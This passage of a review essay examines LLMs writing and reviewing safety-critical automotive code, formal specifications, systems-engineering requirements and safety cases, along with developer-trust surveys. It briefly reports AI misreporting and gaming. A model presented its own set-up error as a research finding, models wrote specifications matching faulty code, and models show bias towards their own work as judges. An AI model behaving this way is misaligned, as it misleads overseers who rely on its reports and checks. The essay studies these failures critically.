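The researchers then use Frama-C, an open-source tool that tries to prove that C code meets such requirements. It works backwards from the required result. Suppose a timer must never exceed 10, and the code contains the line "timer = timer + 1". The result is acceptable only if the timer was at most 9 before that line. The proof succeeds if the code first checks that the timer is below 10, but fails if it checks for "10 or below", because a timer at 10 would then rise to 11. Volvo's seven simulated scenarios could easily miss this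 mistake, but a proof covers every possible value.

Formal verification can't resolve questions that the specification leaves open. GPT-4-turbo wrote seven programs for a backup power steering module, and Frama-C fully verified five of them. Patil and colleagues then used another tool to check whether those five were equivalent. The programs fell into three groups, and the tool could not show that programs in different groups were equivalent. They concluded that the specification allowed several interpretations. This is likely but not certain, because the tool can also fail to match programs that behave identically but are structured very differently.

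Patil and colleagues point out that a human programmer fills such gaps with knowledge of the truck, while the model has only the specification. This makes complete specifications crucial, but the researchers judge them to be rare in industry. They leave open whether completing a specification takes more effort than the LLM saves.

### Why one module succeeded far more often than two others

In a larger, later study, *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification*, Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues (2025) had ten models write C programs for three real vehicle modules. They prompted the models in four ways, with or without a worked example and with or without step-by-step reasoning. Of the 800 programs written for each module, 540 (68%) passed formal verification for the first, 59 (7%) for the second and 46 (6%) for the third.

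These totals combine all the models and prompts, so better models can't explain the first module's success. The difference must come mainly from the modules, their specifications or the difficulty of the proofs. Later work by the same group gives the best clue to which matters most.

In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each wrote two modules. The first blocks a gearbox when the engine might overspeed, and both models produced versions that Frama-C verified. The second warns the driver about low steering fluid, and none of the reported versions passed. The gearbox module reads its inputs and immediately decides whether to block the gearbox. The steering fluid module has to keep a timer between runs, so that a single odd reading doesn't trigger a warning, and it must initialise correctly when the truck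 starts. Its written requirements were also poor. The researchers conclude that verification depends on how complex the module is and how complete its specification is. These two factors probably also explain much of the spread in the 2025 study.

A proof can fail even when the code is correct. Frama-C timed out after ten minutes on the generated steering fluid programs, although it had verified the engineers' own version in about eight seconds. The generated programs may have contained errors, or they may have been correct but written in a way that made them hard to verify. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity, in which verification can fail because the specification is wrong or because the prover is too weak. Some of the roughly 750 programs that failed for each of the two harder modules may therefore have been correct.

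Stronger models have appeared since, and feedback can also help. *VeCoGen* (2024) returned compiler and prover errors to the model, which solved 13 of 15 programming problems. A model has less room to tailor its code to a proof than to a handful of tests, but it can still exploit anything the specification leaves out.

### What people looked for after the proof

A proof of this kind covers the code's results but not how well the code reaches them, so Sevenhuijsen and colleagues also used an industrial code analyser and human evaluation to check the programs against other requirements. The programs often met these requirements too. When they didn't, the usual faults were reading or writing a shared value more than once, or making a variable visible to more of the program than necessary.

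Reading a value repeatedly can be dangerous, even though it may look like a matter of style. Suppose the brake light code reads the supply voltage twice, and another part of the truck's software updates the value in between. The code might then enable the lights based on one voltage and choose their brightness based on another. A proof that treats the voltage as fixed during each run would not reveal this.

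The group later used some of what it had learned from the generated code to write 17 rules. For example, a module may call only permitted functions and must set its variables before reading them. A new tool runs 11 automatic checks based on these rules, so reviewers no longer have to look for those faults by hand. None of the rules forbids reading a shared value twice, so engineers still need another way to find that fault.

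Specifying and verifying each of the two modules took an engineer about two weeks. The engineers' steering fluid program has 88 lines, while its formal specifications have 271, so a reviewer who checks the specifications instead of the code has about three times as many lines to read. The effort is worthwhile only if the company generates new versions of the code often enough, or reuses parts of the specifications elsewhere. The researchers also resolved unclear requirements by studying Scania's existing code, and a new function would have no such code to study.

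### Letting a model write the specification

Since so much of the work is in the specification, companies will be tempted to have an LLM write that too. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three models wrote specifications for 303 C functions, and 31% of the results passed verification. The rate rose from 25% with plain-language input to 40% with the most formal guidance. These rates may overstate the models' ability, since a weak specification is easier to satisfy.

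The more worrying failure is a specification that matches a mistake in the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. If the requirement limits an engine to 6,000 revolutions per minute but the code allows 8,000, the model may write 8,000 into the specification, and the prover will then report the code as correct. In two groups of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 and 21 specifications that matched the faulty code, compared with 12 and 13 that were merely too weak. Specifications that matched the faulty code were much less common than those that failed verification, but they would let a faulty program through.

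At CLEARSY, Claude drafts rules from the Subsets, which makes this mistake less likely. But it can read the simulator's database while drafting, so it could in principle fit a rule to the data that the rule is supposed to check. For instance, if the balises in a demonstration track were 4.8 metres apart, a draft rule with a minimum of 4.5 metres would produce no violations. The reviewer would notice the error only by going back to the clause, and should ideally do so before seeing that the data passed.

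## Systems engineering documents that resemble expert work

A solver can check railway data or vehicle code only after somebody has stated what the system must do. On large projects, systems engineers do much of this, coordinating the specialists and writing the documents that set out what a system is for, how well it must perform and what it may cost. A simulator cannot run these documents, so people check them mainly by reading them.

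### Rewriting the Bulldog documents

Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, had LLMs regenerate documents that experts had written, then compared the two versions. The documents describe Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that detects mines and attacks enemy vehicles. The US Defense Acquisition University created Bulldog for teaching.

The team split the documents into 52 passages of one or two paragraphs and wrote a prompt for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude each answered every prompt without seeing their other answers. A standing instruction described the vehicle and its missions, and told the model to write as a systems engineer with over 30 years of experience.

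The team tried three versions of the prompts. The first named the passage to write, and the second gave more detail about what to cover. The third also set a length limit based on the experts' passage, such as four sentences.

The team compared the versions using a measure called MAUVE. It sorts passages into groups of similar text and compares how the experts' and the model's passages are spread across the groups. The score falls if the model writes things that experts wouldn't, or never writes the kinds of things they do. A score of 1 means the two collections have the same spread.

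No model scored above 0.001 with the first two versions of the prompts. With the third, GPT-4 scored 0.91, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.97 and Claude 0.99. Topcu and colleagues conclude that only an expert could have steered the models to such expert-like text. But the biggest change in the third version was the length limit. Anyone who had the experts' answer to measure could add that limit, but an engineer writing a new document has no such answer.

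The jump also shows how little MAUVE measures content. A limit on length could not have added to the models' knowledge of ground vehicles, yet it raised their scores from almost nothing to almost perfect. MAUVE also compares whole collections, so a set of passages can score highly even if every number in it is wrong. The metric needs at least 50 passages and preferably well over 100, so 52 is barely enough.

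The paper contains an accidental example of how hard it is to tell LLM-generated text from expert text. One figure presents a paragraph about future battlefields as an LLM's output, but a later table attributes the same paragraph, word for word, to the human experts, so one of the labels is presumably wrong.

### Three faults behind the expert style

The team then compared the highest-scoring set, Claude's answers to the third version of the prompts, with the experts' passages. Two analysts independently noted the differences, and a third sorted them into three failure modes.

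The first is defining requirements too early. Many of the passages belong to a document that describes users' needs before engineers choose a design. One prompt asked for a brief "environmental" attribute. The experts wrote that the system must comply with US environmental regulations and international treaties. Claude wrote that the vehicle "shall be operable" from −20 to +60°C, in sandstorms, rain, snow, fog and "adverse weather". It gave no source for the temperatures and didn't define adverse weather.

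The experts' answer covered protecting the environment from the vehicle, while Claude's listed environmental conditions the vehicle needed protection from. The prompt allowed either reading. A reader who saw only Claude's answer would find a sensible list under the right heading and have no reason to ask about environmental law.

Topcu and colleagues found "shall" statements without proper support in over half of the answers to 35 prompts of this kind. The experts also used "shall", so the word alone is a poor warning sign. A statement is a problem when no analysis supports the detail that follows "shall".

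A second example is more serious. Bulldog has to keep a laser on a moving target for 5 to 10 seconds while an aircraft prepares to attack. The experts therefore required the vehicle to send target data and to contact the aircraft, each in under 10 seconds. Claude instead required unmanned vehicles to share data over a range of 10 km, and ideally 50 km, and left out the aircraft. A radio link could meet Claude's requirement and still take 30 seconds to deliver the data. Claude's version uses the right vocabulary, so a reader would notice the problem only by going back to the mission and asking what the link was for.

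The second failure mode is unsupported numbers. For the cost of one vehicle, Claude gave a maximum of $383 million, while the experts' figure was $0.6 million. When asked separately for the cost of owning the whole fleet, Claude gave a maximum of $25 million, against the experts' $3.5 billion. Claude's two figures also contradict each other, because buying and running every vehicle would cost about a fifteenth as much as buying one.

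Anyone who knows what military vehicles cost would reject the first figure at once. The second looks reasonable by itself, and a reader would notice the contradiction only by comparing the two entries. Each includes a maximum, target, budget year and rationale, as expected. The experts' short rationale doesn't explain where $0.6 million comes from either, so a reader can't tell the good number from the bad one from the surrounding text.

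Newer models can still produce unsupported numbers, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in some of the safety constraints it wrote for Iowa State University's hazard analysis tool.

The third failure mode is overspecification, which means adding demands that nobody asked for. For logistics, the experts required the vehicle to be available for more than 80% of the time, and ideally 95%. They defined availability as:

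time between failures / (time between failures + repair time + waiting time for parts and support)

where each term is an average. Claude instead required the vehicle to operate for 96 hours without new supplies, and ideally 336. Its rationale mentioned all three terms of the experts' formula but didn't connect them to the requirement. Suppose a vehicle runs for 336 hours between failures and then waits three weeks for a part. It meets Claude's higher target but is available for only 40% of the time, half the experts' minimum. The familiar terms in the rationale could easily persuade a hurried reader that someone had done the calculation.

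Overspecification can also make a requirement impossible to test. The experts' requirement for protecting troops was a 95% chance of detecting a mine. No test of a mine-detecting vehicle could verify Claude's version, which required the vehicle to protect soldiers, civilians and infrastructure from dangers that included terrorism, natural disasters and disease, well enough to preserve "continuity of government".

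Claude did some tasks well, such as following the format and summarising the background. When asked how the vehicle would reach the battlefield, it listed suitable ships, aircraft and lorries. Topcu and colleagues thought this list could help designers consider vibration and shocks early, although it was too detailed for the document.

The study covers one imaginary vehicle and one run of old models, and the analysts knew which passages came from an LLM. Apart from the "shall" statements, the paper doesn't count how often each fault occurred, nor does it test whether reviewers would miss the faults. The analysts had the experts' version for comparison when they found the faults, which a reviewer of a new document wouldn't have.

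### Can another model review the requirements?

If reading for content takes so much expertise, a company might ask a second model to do it. Two of the same researchers later tested this idea with colleagues in *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026). They asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to judge 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station, taken from a NASA design competition.

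The models reviewed the requirements against seven quality criteria from the International Council on Systems Engineering. They received a description of the project, a plan of how the arm would be used, and a short explanation of each criterion, but no worked examples. Each model repeated the review 100 times. Three members of the research team, two with decades of experience, had judged the requirements separately and then agreed on the correct answers.

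Claude Opus 4.7, the newest Anthropic model in the test, typically found 33% of the problems and raised a false alarm in 11% of the cases where there was none. In numbers, it found about 10 of 30 problems and raised about 10 false alarms. GPT-5 found the most, with 47%, but its false alarm rate was 24%. (The paper's abstract combines the 47% with the 11% and credits both to an Anthropic model, but no model achieved both.)

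As with the hazard ratings in SAFARI, accuracy alone would have hidden this weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 74% of its judgements, no better than a program that never reports a problem.

The paper reports separate rates for each criterion. Working back from them gives these typical counts for Claude Opus 4.7:

| Criterion | Question for the reviewer | Problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
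| Correct | Does it accurately reflect the need behind it? | 8 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| Necessary | Does the system need it? | 1 of 1 | 2 of 12 |
| Complete | Does it say enough to meet the need? | 1 of 2 | 1 of 11 |
| Appropriate | Is the level of detail right? | 1 of 2 | 0 of 11 |
| Singular | Does it state only one thing? | 1 of 2 | 2 of 11 |
| Unambiguous | Can readers take it in only one way? | 2 of 4 | 3 of 9 |
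| Conforming | Does it follow the style rules? | 5 of 10 | 2 of 3 |

Shefa and colleagues stress that the model missed every necessity problem in all 100 runs, but there was only one. The evidence on correctness is stronger, because the model found just one of the nine problems even in its best runs. Correctness faults matter most in the Bulldog documents, where a requirement about range appeared in place of one about time. The model did better at finding problems with ambiguity and style, which a reader can often judge from the sentence alone.

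About half of Claude Opus 4.7's warnings were wrong. Rejecting a false alarm takes a reviewer time, but believing one is worse, because engineers may then rewrite a sound requirement and repeat the tests that depend on it. People also learn to ignore a tool that gives too many false alarms.

A reviewer who misses a problem sees no consequences at the time, but the problem becomes more expensive to fix once other people have built on the requirement. Shefa and colleagues cite research estimating that correcting a requirement costs about 8 times as much during design as at the start, 100 times as much during integration and testing, and over 1,500 times as much once the system is in use. A person would still have to read all 13 requirements to find the 20 problems that Claude Opus 4.7 missed, so the model saves little reading.

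Not all of these problems would have led to such costs. Developers in the NASA competition produced working designs from the requirements, although the researchers found at least one fault in each of the 13. The paper doesn't report how often the three researchers agreed before their discussion. It also doesn't report how many problems an ordinary reviewer would find in the same time, and a tired engineer might find fewer than 47%.

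The results varied widely from run to run. Claude Opus 4.7 found 13% of the problems in its worst run and 50% in its best, and a user who runs it once can't tell whether the run was good or bad. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the problems, while the older GPT-5 found 47%. The newest models in the test date from April 2026. Stronger ones have come out since, and better prompts might also help, but a company would have to measure any improvement on its own kind of requirements.

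### Reviewing safety arguments

A safety case takes more work to review because its claims and evidence have to support each other. Safety cases are a type of assurance case, a document that can also argue that a system is secure or reliable. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review published cases for a lane management system, a pump that delivers pain medicine, a messaging server and part of Baidu's self-driving software. They used three kinds of prompt and four review criteria and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

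One researcher rated all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. DeepSeek-R1 did best when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and a sample review. It averaged 1.1 to 1.3 on the criteria for explaining its points, but 1.9 to 3.0 on those for usefulness. A model's review can therefore have the same weakness as a model's draft, with detailed explanations of points that don't help much.

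The pump's safety case claims that the design prevents the pump from giving too much medicine, but offers no evidence. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. The case also uses the label "G3" for both that claim and another about giving too little medicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither claim had any support, although the second did. An engineer who trusted this review could waste time looking for evidence that the case already contained.

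The models often missed some of the duplicate labels, which a short script could find every time. They also criticised claims that relied on outside documents, because they hadn't been given those documents. Both problems are fairly easy to fix, but the models' disagreement about quality is harder to deal with. When they scored the cases, their agreement was close to chance, and often slightly below it. The agreement statistic can exaggerate disagreement when most scores are similar, as they were here, but a company still couldn't treat one model's score as an objective grade.

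Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't measure what share the models found. They conclude that models can highlight issues or speed up a review but can't replace the reviewer. The pump example supports the claim about highlighting issues, but the claim about speed is a guess because they didn't time any reviewers.

The automated judge in the SAFARI hazard benchmark had an easier task than a reviewer of a new safety case, because it could compare each description with an expert's version.

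### Models that prefer their own work

A reviewing model may also be biased towards text it wrote, and using a stronger model may not remove this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more biased. If an engineer corrects a model's draft and the company asks the same model which version is better, it may choose the one with the error. The company can use a different model for the review, but the two models may miss the same errors, as AUMOVIO's team warned about its checkers.

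Models can also overlook mistakes in their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own set-up. A reader of the report would have seen a clear result supported by data.

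*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Those tasks included planning research and designing graphics, so models may do better or worse at reviewing engineering documents.

### What a model reviewer could still add

The usual reply to these results is that a model can be a useful reviewer even if it isn't good enough to approve a document. Shefa and colleagues recommend using models to support human reviewers, for instance by pointing out some problems early. A model could widen the search for faults or help people decide what to read first.

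The best evidence for this comes from a second set of requirements, which Shefa and colleagues used to check their results. Students with no training in systems engineering had written them in 20 minutes for a device that helps wheelchair users reach books. On this set, GPT-5 found 61% of the problems, and 97% of its warnings were right. Part of the improvement came from the set itself, since more than half of the judgements concerned a real problem and even random warnings would often have been right. But that doesn't explain why GPT-5's false alarm rate also fell from 24% to 3%. A model could therefore be useful for checking rough drafts first, so that experts don't have to spend their time on obvious faults.

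That is less helpful for generated documents, because they rarely look rough. The Bulldog passages were closer to the NASA requirements but had faults that a reader can find only by thinking about the mission.

Whether adding a model increases the number of problems found depends on which problems it finds and how carefully the engineer still reads. Suppose an engineer finds 60% of the problems in a document and a model finds 33%. If their findings are independent, together they find 1 − (0.40 × 0.67), or about 73%. If the model finds only problems the engineer would have found anyway, the total stays at 60%. If the engineer reads less carefully because of the model and finds only 40%, the total is again about 60%, even if their findings are independent. None of these studies had people review the same documents with and without a model, so nobody knows which case is closest to the truth.

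There is even less evidence for letting a model decide what people read first. The benchmark recorded only whether a problem existed, not how serious it was, so it can't show whether a model would rank the most serious ones first. Claude Opus 4.7's results suggest that it would rank them badly. If engineers started with the requirements it flagged and ran out of time, they would fix vague wording and leave most of the incorrect requirements unread.

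Narrower tasks look more promising. Topcu and colleagues suggest using models to tidy up wording and check documents for consistency. A model given both of Bulldog's cost entries might well detect that the fleet was supposed to cost less than a single vehicle, but an engineer would still have to work out what the vehicles should cost.

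## What engineers say about trusting generated work

Interviews and surveys can show what engineers believe they need to check, what evidence they accept and when they would be willing to stop checking, but not whether a reviewer would catch a wrong cost figure or a missing requirement. The study closest to safety-critical work is small, and the larger ones cover software developers in general.

### Four companies that make embedded software

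*Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, January 2026) reports on ten senior engineers and technical experts at four companies that were trying out LLMs for embedded software, which runs inside products such as brake controllers and industrial machines. The companies work in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery.

In group interviews, the engineers described what they had tried and what worried them. They then used a shared polling tool to discuss the next three to five years. They divided 100 points among possible improvements, such as fewer hallucinations or better oracles. They also answered open questions, including when the human in the loop could be skipped. Two researchers sorted the results into 11 emerging practices and 14 challenges.

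Some participants mentioned safety requirements in the car industry, but the paper doesn't specify how many of the ten worked on products that could injure people. The researchers also chose participants involved in AI projects at their own companies, so colleagues who had rejected the tools were probably missing from the sample.

Participants stressed that engineers must stay in charge. One from the electronics company said the arrangement works best when "the engineer keeps control of the method". A participant at the machinery company said developers have to rewrite the generated code rather than just take it. This is a much stronger check than approving a draft, because it is hard to rewrite code without understanding it. It also uses up some of the time the model saved.

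The electronics company found that a model did much better once it had access to a compiler. Sun and Staron describe a broader practice in which simulators and tests also send results back to the model. But the engineers they quote mention only the compiler and a coding assistant, and a compiler can't catch code that compiles but does the wrong thing.

Some companies also treat prompts as engineering documents. Developers at the energy control company share a set of instructions and keep them under version control, and one participant in the study described saving every prompt used for production code. If a reviewer finds that a draft omits a case, the prompt shows whether anyone asked for it. But the energy control company had no process for recording which model version produced the code, so it couldn't repeat the generation later.

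An engineer at an electronics company pointed out that they can retrieve a ten-year-old compiler but not a ten-year-old LLM. This is a serious problem for products that need support for ten years or more, because the supplier of a hosted model can change or withdraw it at any time. A company could avoid this by storing a model with downloadable weights, though it would also have to preserve the software and settings needed to run it.

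Sun and Staron suggest that companies may have to accept code that behaves the same way under fixed conditions, rather than requiring identical code. This is reasonable, but showing that code behaves the same way can be hard. At Scania, researchers couldn't show that five programs meeting the same formal specification were all equivalent.

Developers at the electronics company hesitated to try AI tools because experimenting made them look less productive by the company's measures. The same measures could discourage careful review, since an hour spent reading a draft adds no new feature.

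### When could a company skip the human?

The participants agreed that people must review software that affects safety or legal compliance. They thought companies could automate more of the work on documentation, test generation and software builds that never reach a customer. Sun and Staron propose basing the amount of oversight on the type of artefact and the AI agent's proven reliability.

The type of artefact is a poor guide to its risk. A hazard analysis is documentation, but a mistake in it can affect the whole project. A generated test may be harmless if a developer uses it to explore an idea, but dangerous if a company relies on it to release brake software. It would be safer to base the amount of review on how people will use the artefact.

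One engineer noted that people trust compilers without checking every instruction, and thought they might one day trust AI agents in the same way. Better models would make this more plausible, but part of the difference between compilers and LLMs would remain. A compiler starts from source code that specifies exactly what the program should do, while an LLM usually starts from a prompt that leaves many details open. Even a very capable model has to fill in some of those details, so someone still has to check whether the result is what the engineer wanted.

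### Rising use and uncertain trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers in 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it and 3% trusted it highly. The most common complaint, from 66%, was about solutions that are almost right, and 45% said that debugging generated code takes more time.

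Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in AI tools fell while use grew. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Trust may have fallen because more people had seen the tools fail, and later users may have been more sceptical from the start.

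The decline may also have ended. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) has 30,903 responses from 169 countries. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), from Ardan Labs, which sells software training and consulting, says it will show where confidence is growing. Models improved a lot between the two surveys, so the 2025 figures are best read as a record of that year.

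Smaller surveys give a better idea of the reasons for such answers. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries about how they used AI, its benefits and its problems. About 82% of the users agreed that AI improved the quality of their work. Yet when asked about challenges, 48% mentioned incorrect or invented output and 26% the effort of checking it.

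Both can be true if people catch most of the errors, but few respondents could have known whether they did. Of those who answered a question about measurement, 58% used no objective measure of size, productivity or quality.

For *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*, Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 109, most of them in Germany, about their tools, prompts and problems. The interviewees described a shift from writing code to reviewing it. In the survey, 76% said AI had made them faster overall, but only 40% said it had made them better at fixing bugs. One respondent said that fixing bugs now takes longer "because you are not fixing your own code".

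People who saw distrust of the output as a bigger problem tended to report smaller gains in speed (the correlation was −0.33, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Felder and colleagues suggest that checking may use up the time saved, but also that small gains may make people distrustful. If checking does use up the time, a company that rewards speed would favour the people who check least.

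### Checking the code but asking the model

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software professionals in 17 countries, most of them recruited through an online platform for research participants. Most said they would not be comfortable using generated code in production without human review. A minority said they would, and a smaller group would do so only for non-critical tasks.

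About half of the participants said they often or very often turned to an LLM instead of consulting documentation or colleagues. The researchers treat this as a sign of over-reliance, even among people who review the output. This matters in safety-critical work because a reviewer needs an independent source to check against. Suppose an engineer asks the model which signal controls the windscreen wipers, then uses its answer to review the model's code. If the answer and the code both use the same wrong signal, the code will appear correct.

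For most of the questions about signs of addiction to LLMs, such as failed attempts to cut down, more than half of the participants answered "often" or "very often". But when participants explained in their own words how they would work without an LLM, few described strong emotions, and 35 said its absence would have little or no effect. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence of addiction than they first appear.

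### Reviewing changes written by people and by AI

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how reviewers decide. It surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone reviews before they are added. Each person answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. More than three-quarters had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI.

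| Reviewers' answers | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would usually approve once they have reasoned through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
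| Approve and record the doubt if they can't verify part of a change in time | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves that doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop the review because it is unclear who is responsible for the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers said they would use tests more often for AI-written changes, but were less willing to accept passing tests as a reason to approve a change. Some respondents worried that generated tests may repeat the code's mistakes, although the survey doesn't show that such tests are worse.

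Overall, 61% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, but they used about as many kinds of checks for those changes (2.9 on average) as for human-written ones (3.0). The main difference was that they relied more on their own reasoning for AI-written changes. This is a drawback in safety-critical work, because another engineer can repeat a test but can't examine a colleague's reasoning unless the colleague has written it down.

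People's behaviour may also differ from their survey answers, especially when they are asked to compare human and AI work directly. In an experiment cited by Rahman and colleagues, labelling code as written by a person or an AI had no clear effect on what 385 developers accepted.

None of these surveys reports separate results for safety-critical systems. Giray and colleagues included respondents from the car industry, and de Souza Santos and colleagues asked which kinds of systems people developed, but neither study compared answers across these groups. Rahman and colleagues recruited mainly through open-source projects and LinkedIn. The pilot at AUMOVIO is closer to safety-critical work. Its nine developers didn't fully trust the assistant despite its good scores, but they are too few to show how common such caution is.

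### Is generated code harder to review?

Rahman and colleagues also asked what makes it harder to approve AI-written changes than human ones. Of the 225 people who answered, 158 (70%) described it as harder. By contrast, the experts the Volvo Cars group interviewed at two car makers found generated code easy to understand and thought it took no more time to review.

The survey question's wording probably encouraged people to say that approval was harder. The two groups also had different work in mind, since the car experts had watched demonstrations of small driving functions, while most survey respondents had experience of changes to larger, existing programs. The respondents' most common complaint, from 41% of those who found approval harder, was that AI lacked knowledge of the project and its constraints. About 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 27% mentioned the size of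 the changes.

These problems can occur even if every line is easy to read. A clear function may duplicate an existing one or break a rule the team never wrote down. Production car software is more like the programs in the survey than like small functions, so the experts' good experience with small functions may not carry over to it.

Reviewers also have fewer chances to ask questions. While 71% of respondents would ask a human author to clarify difficult logic, only 50% would ask the person who had prompted an AI. That person may not know why the model produced a particular solution. About a third of respondents therefore wanted a summary of which parts the AI had generated, and a similar share wanted a statement that someone could explain and maintain the change.

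A developer could sign such a statement without having understood the code, so a reviewer might check by asking the developer to explain one of the critical cases.

### Does experience make people more sceptical?

The surveys seem to disagree about how much engineers trust generated work, partly because their questions differed. Felder and colleagues found that 78% of engineers with less than five years of experience thought that very specific instructions worked well, compared with 39% of those with more than 15 years. The researchers suggest that experienced staff trust the models less. But the question was about prompts, and senior engineers may have harder problems that are difficult to specify.

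In the survey by Giray and colleagues, the most experienced group was the most positive. About 84% of people with at least ten years of experience said AI improved the quality of their work, compared with 80% of those with up to four years. The less experienced group had only 35 people, so two more positive answers would have reversed the order. The groups differed more in their negative answers, which came from about 20% of the less experienced group and 6% of the most experienced.

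Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers at every level of experience, including those who had just started and those with ten years' experience, typically rated their trust in AI-written changes one point lower on a five-point scale. De Souza Santos and colleagues found that senior professionals were less likely than others to prefer an LLM to documentation or co-workers.

These findings are compatible. Senior engineers may find AI helpful in their own work because they can quickly spot its mistakes, yet still be wary of code someone else has generated. A company therefore can't assume that its senior staff will be the strictest reviewers, or that a junior who says they distrust AI will know where to look for errors.

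### Checking what you never learned to write

Several senior engineers told Felder and colleagues that juniors who rely on AI might never learn to solve problems in depth and would then depend on tools whose work they couldn't validate. One survey respondent predicted that developers would eventually be unable to write programs without AI.

This worry was less prominent when Giray and colleagues asked people to list challenges in their own words. Only about 3% mentioned over-reliance, and seven people mentioned the loss of human skills. In the same survey, 84% were confident they could learn the skills needed to work with AI. But people who have never learned to write a certain kind of code may not realise what they are missing when they review it.

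More than half of the reviewers told Rahman and colleagues that they relied mainly on their own reasoning before approving AI-written code, and a fifth said they rewrote some of the difficult logic as a check. These habits are a stronger reason for concern because they require skills that juniors might fail to develop. For example, a reviewer who has never had to handle a failed sensor may not think of missing readings as a critical case.

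However, AI may help people acquire those skills. In the survey by Felder and colleagues, 73% said it helped them learn new topics faster. Knowledge of the product may also matter more than programming in some reviews. A participant from the communications company in Sun and Staron's study said demand was growing for domain expertise over pure programming. A brake engineer who writes little code might notice an unsafe response time that a skilled programmer would miss.

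None of these studies tested whether juniors can validate generated work. De Souza Santos and colleagues came closest to asking about lost skill when they had participants imagine a day without LLMs. Of the 119 participants, 45 expected to be slower or less efficient, but someone can work slowly without AI and still be good at finding its mistakes. A better test would be to give the same faulty code to juniors who learned with AI and juniors who learned without it, and count the faults each group found.

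### What an 85% adoption rate measures

Companies can also look at what engineers do with generated work instead of asking their opinions. The simplest measure is how much of it they accept. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts tests for a large consumer internet company. An engineer supplies a short description of a task, such as adding a hashtag to a list of favourites, and a recording of the network traffic while someone performs it. The tool finds the relevant requests and writes a test that repeats them and checks the responses.

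In nine months the tool generated 3,196 tests, and engineers adopted 2,730 of them (85.4%). The paper presents this as confirmation that the tests work correctly and are easy to maintain. But the adoption rate depends on the reviewers as well as the tests:

adoption rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of drafts that are correct, a is the share of correct drafts that engineers adopt, and b is the share of wrong drafts that they adopt. If 85.4% of the drafts were correct and the engineers adopted every correct draft and no wrong ones, the adoption rate would be 85.4%. It would also be 85.4% if only 70% were correct and the engineers adopted 95% of the correct drafts and 63% of the wrong ones. In that case, about 600 of the adopted tests, or 22%, would be wrong.

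Trust in the reviewers' approval is warranted only if b is low, and the adoption rate can't reveal that.

Engineers could easily adopt a bad test, because a test that checks too little usually runs without trouble. The tool removes checks when their target is missing, ambiguous or likely to change between runs. This avoids false alarms but also makes the test less likely to detect a fault. The team learned that users would rather have a lower-quality draft that ran than a more accurate process that stopped halfway. One group of testers praised a week in which all its scheduled tests succeeded, but tests that couldn't detect any faults would also have succeeded.

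Adoption also varied widely within the company. In the four weakest business lines, engineers adopted between 0% and 55.6% of the tests. In two of these lines, the tool found the right requests, but engineers had to rewrite the checks because the content changed constantly. The other two relied on communication methods that the tool handled badly. A manager who saw only the 85.4% average might introduce the tool in a similar business line and expect it to work.

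Other results in the paper are better evidence of quality than the adoption rate. In a separate evaluation of 51 scenarios, 42 drafts were an exact match and another 8 were usable after minor edits. Several teams also said that adopted tests had exposed real faults. One team reported that its "server-side recall rate" rose from 6% to 29%. If this is the share of server faults that the team's tests caught, the tests still missed most of the faults.

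Engineers used the tool more over time, and at its peak it produced 57% of the company's new tests. You et al. attribute the slow start to engineers trying the tool on less critical features before they trusted it. That is plausible, but the tool also saved a lot of work, which would encourage its use whether or not engineers had become better at judging its tests. As with CLEARSY's rules, planting faults would show how many of the adopted tests can detect faults.

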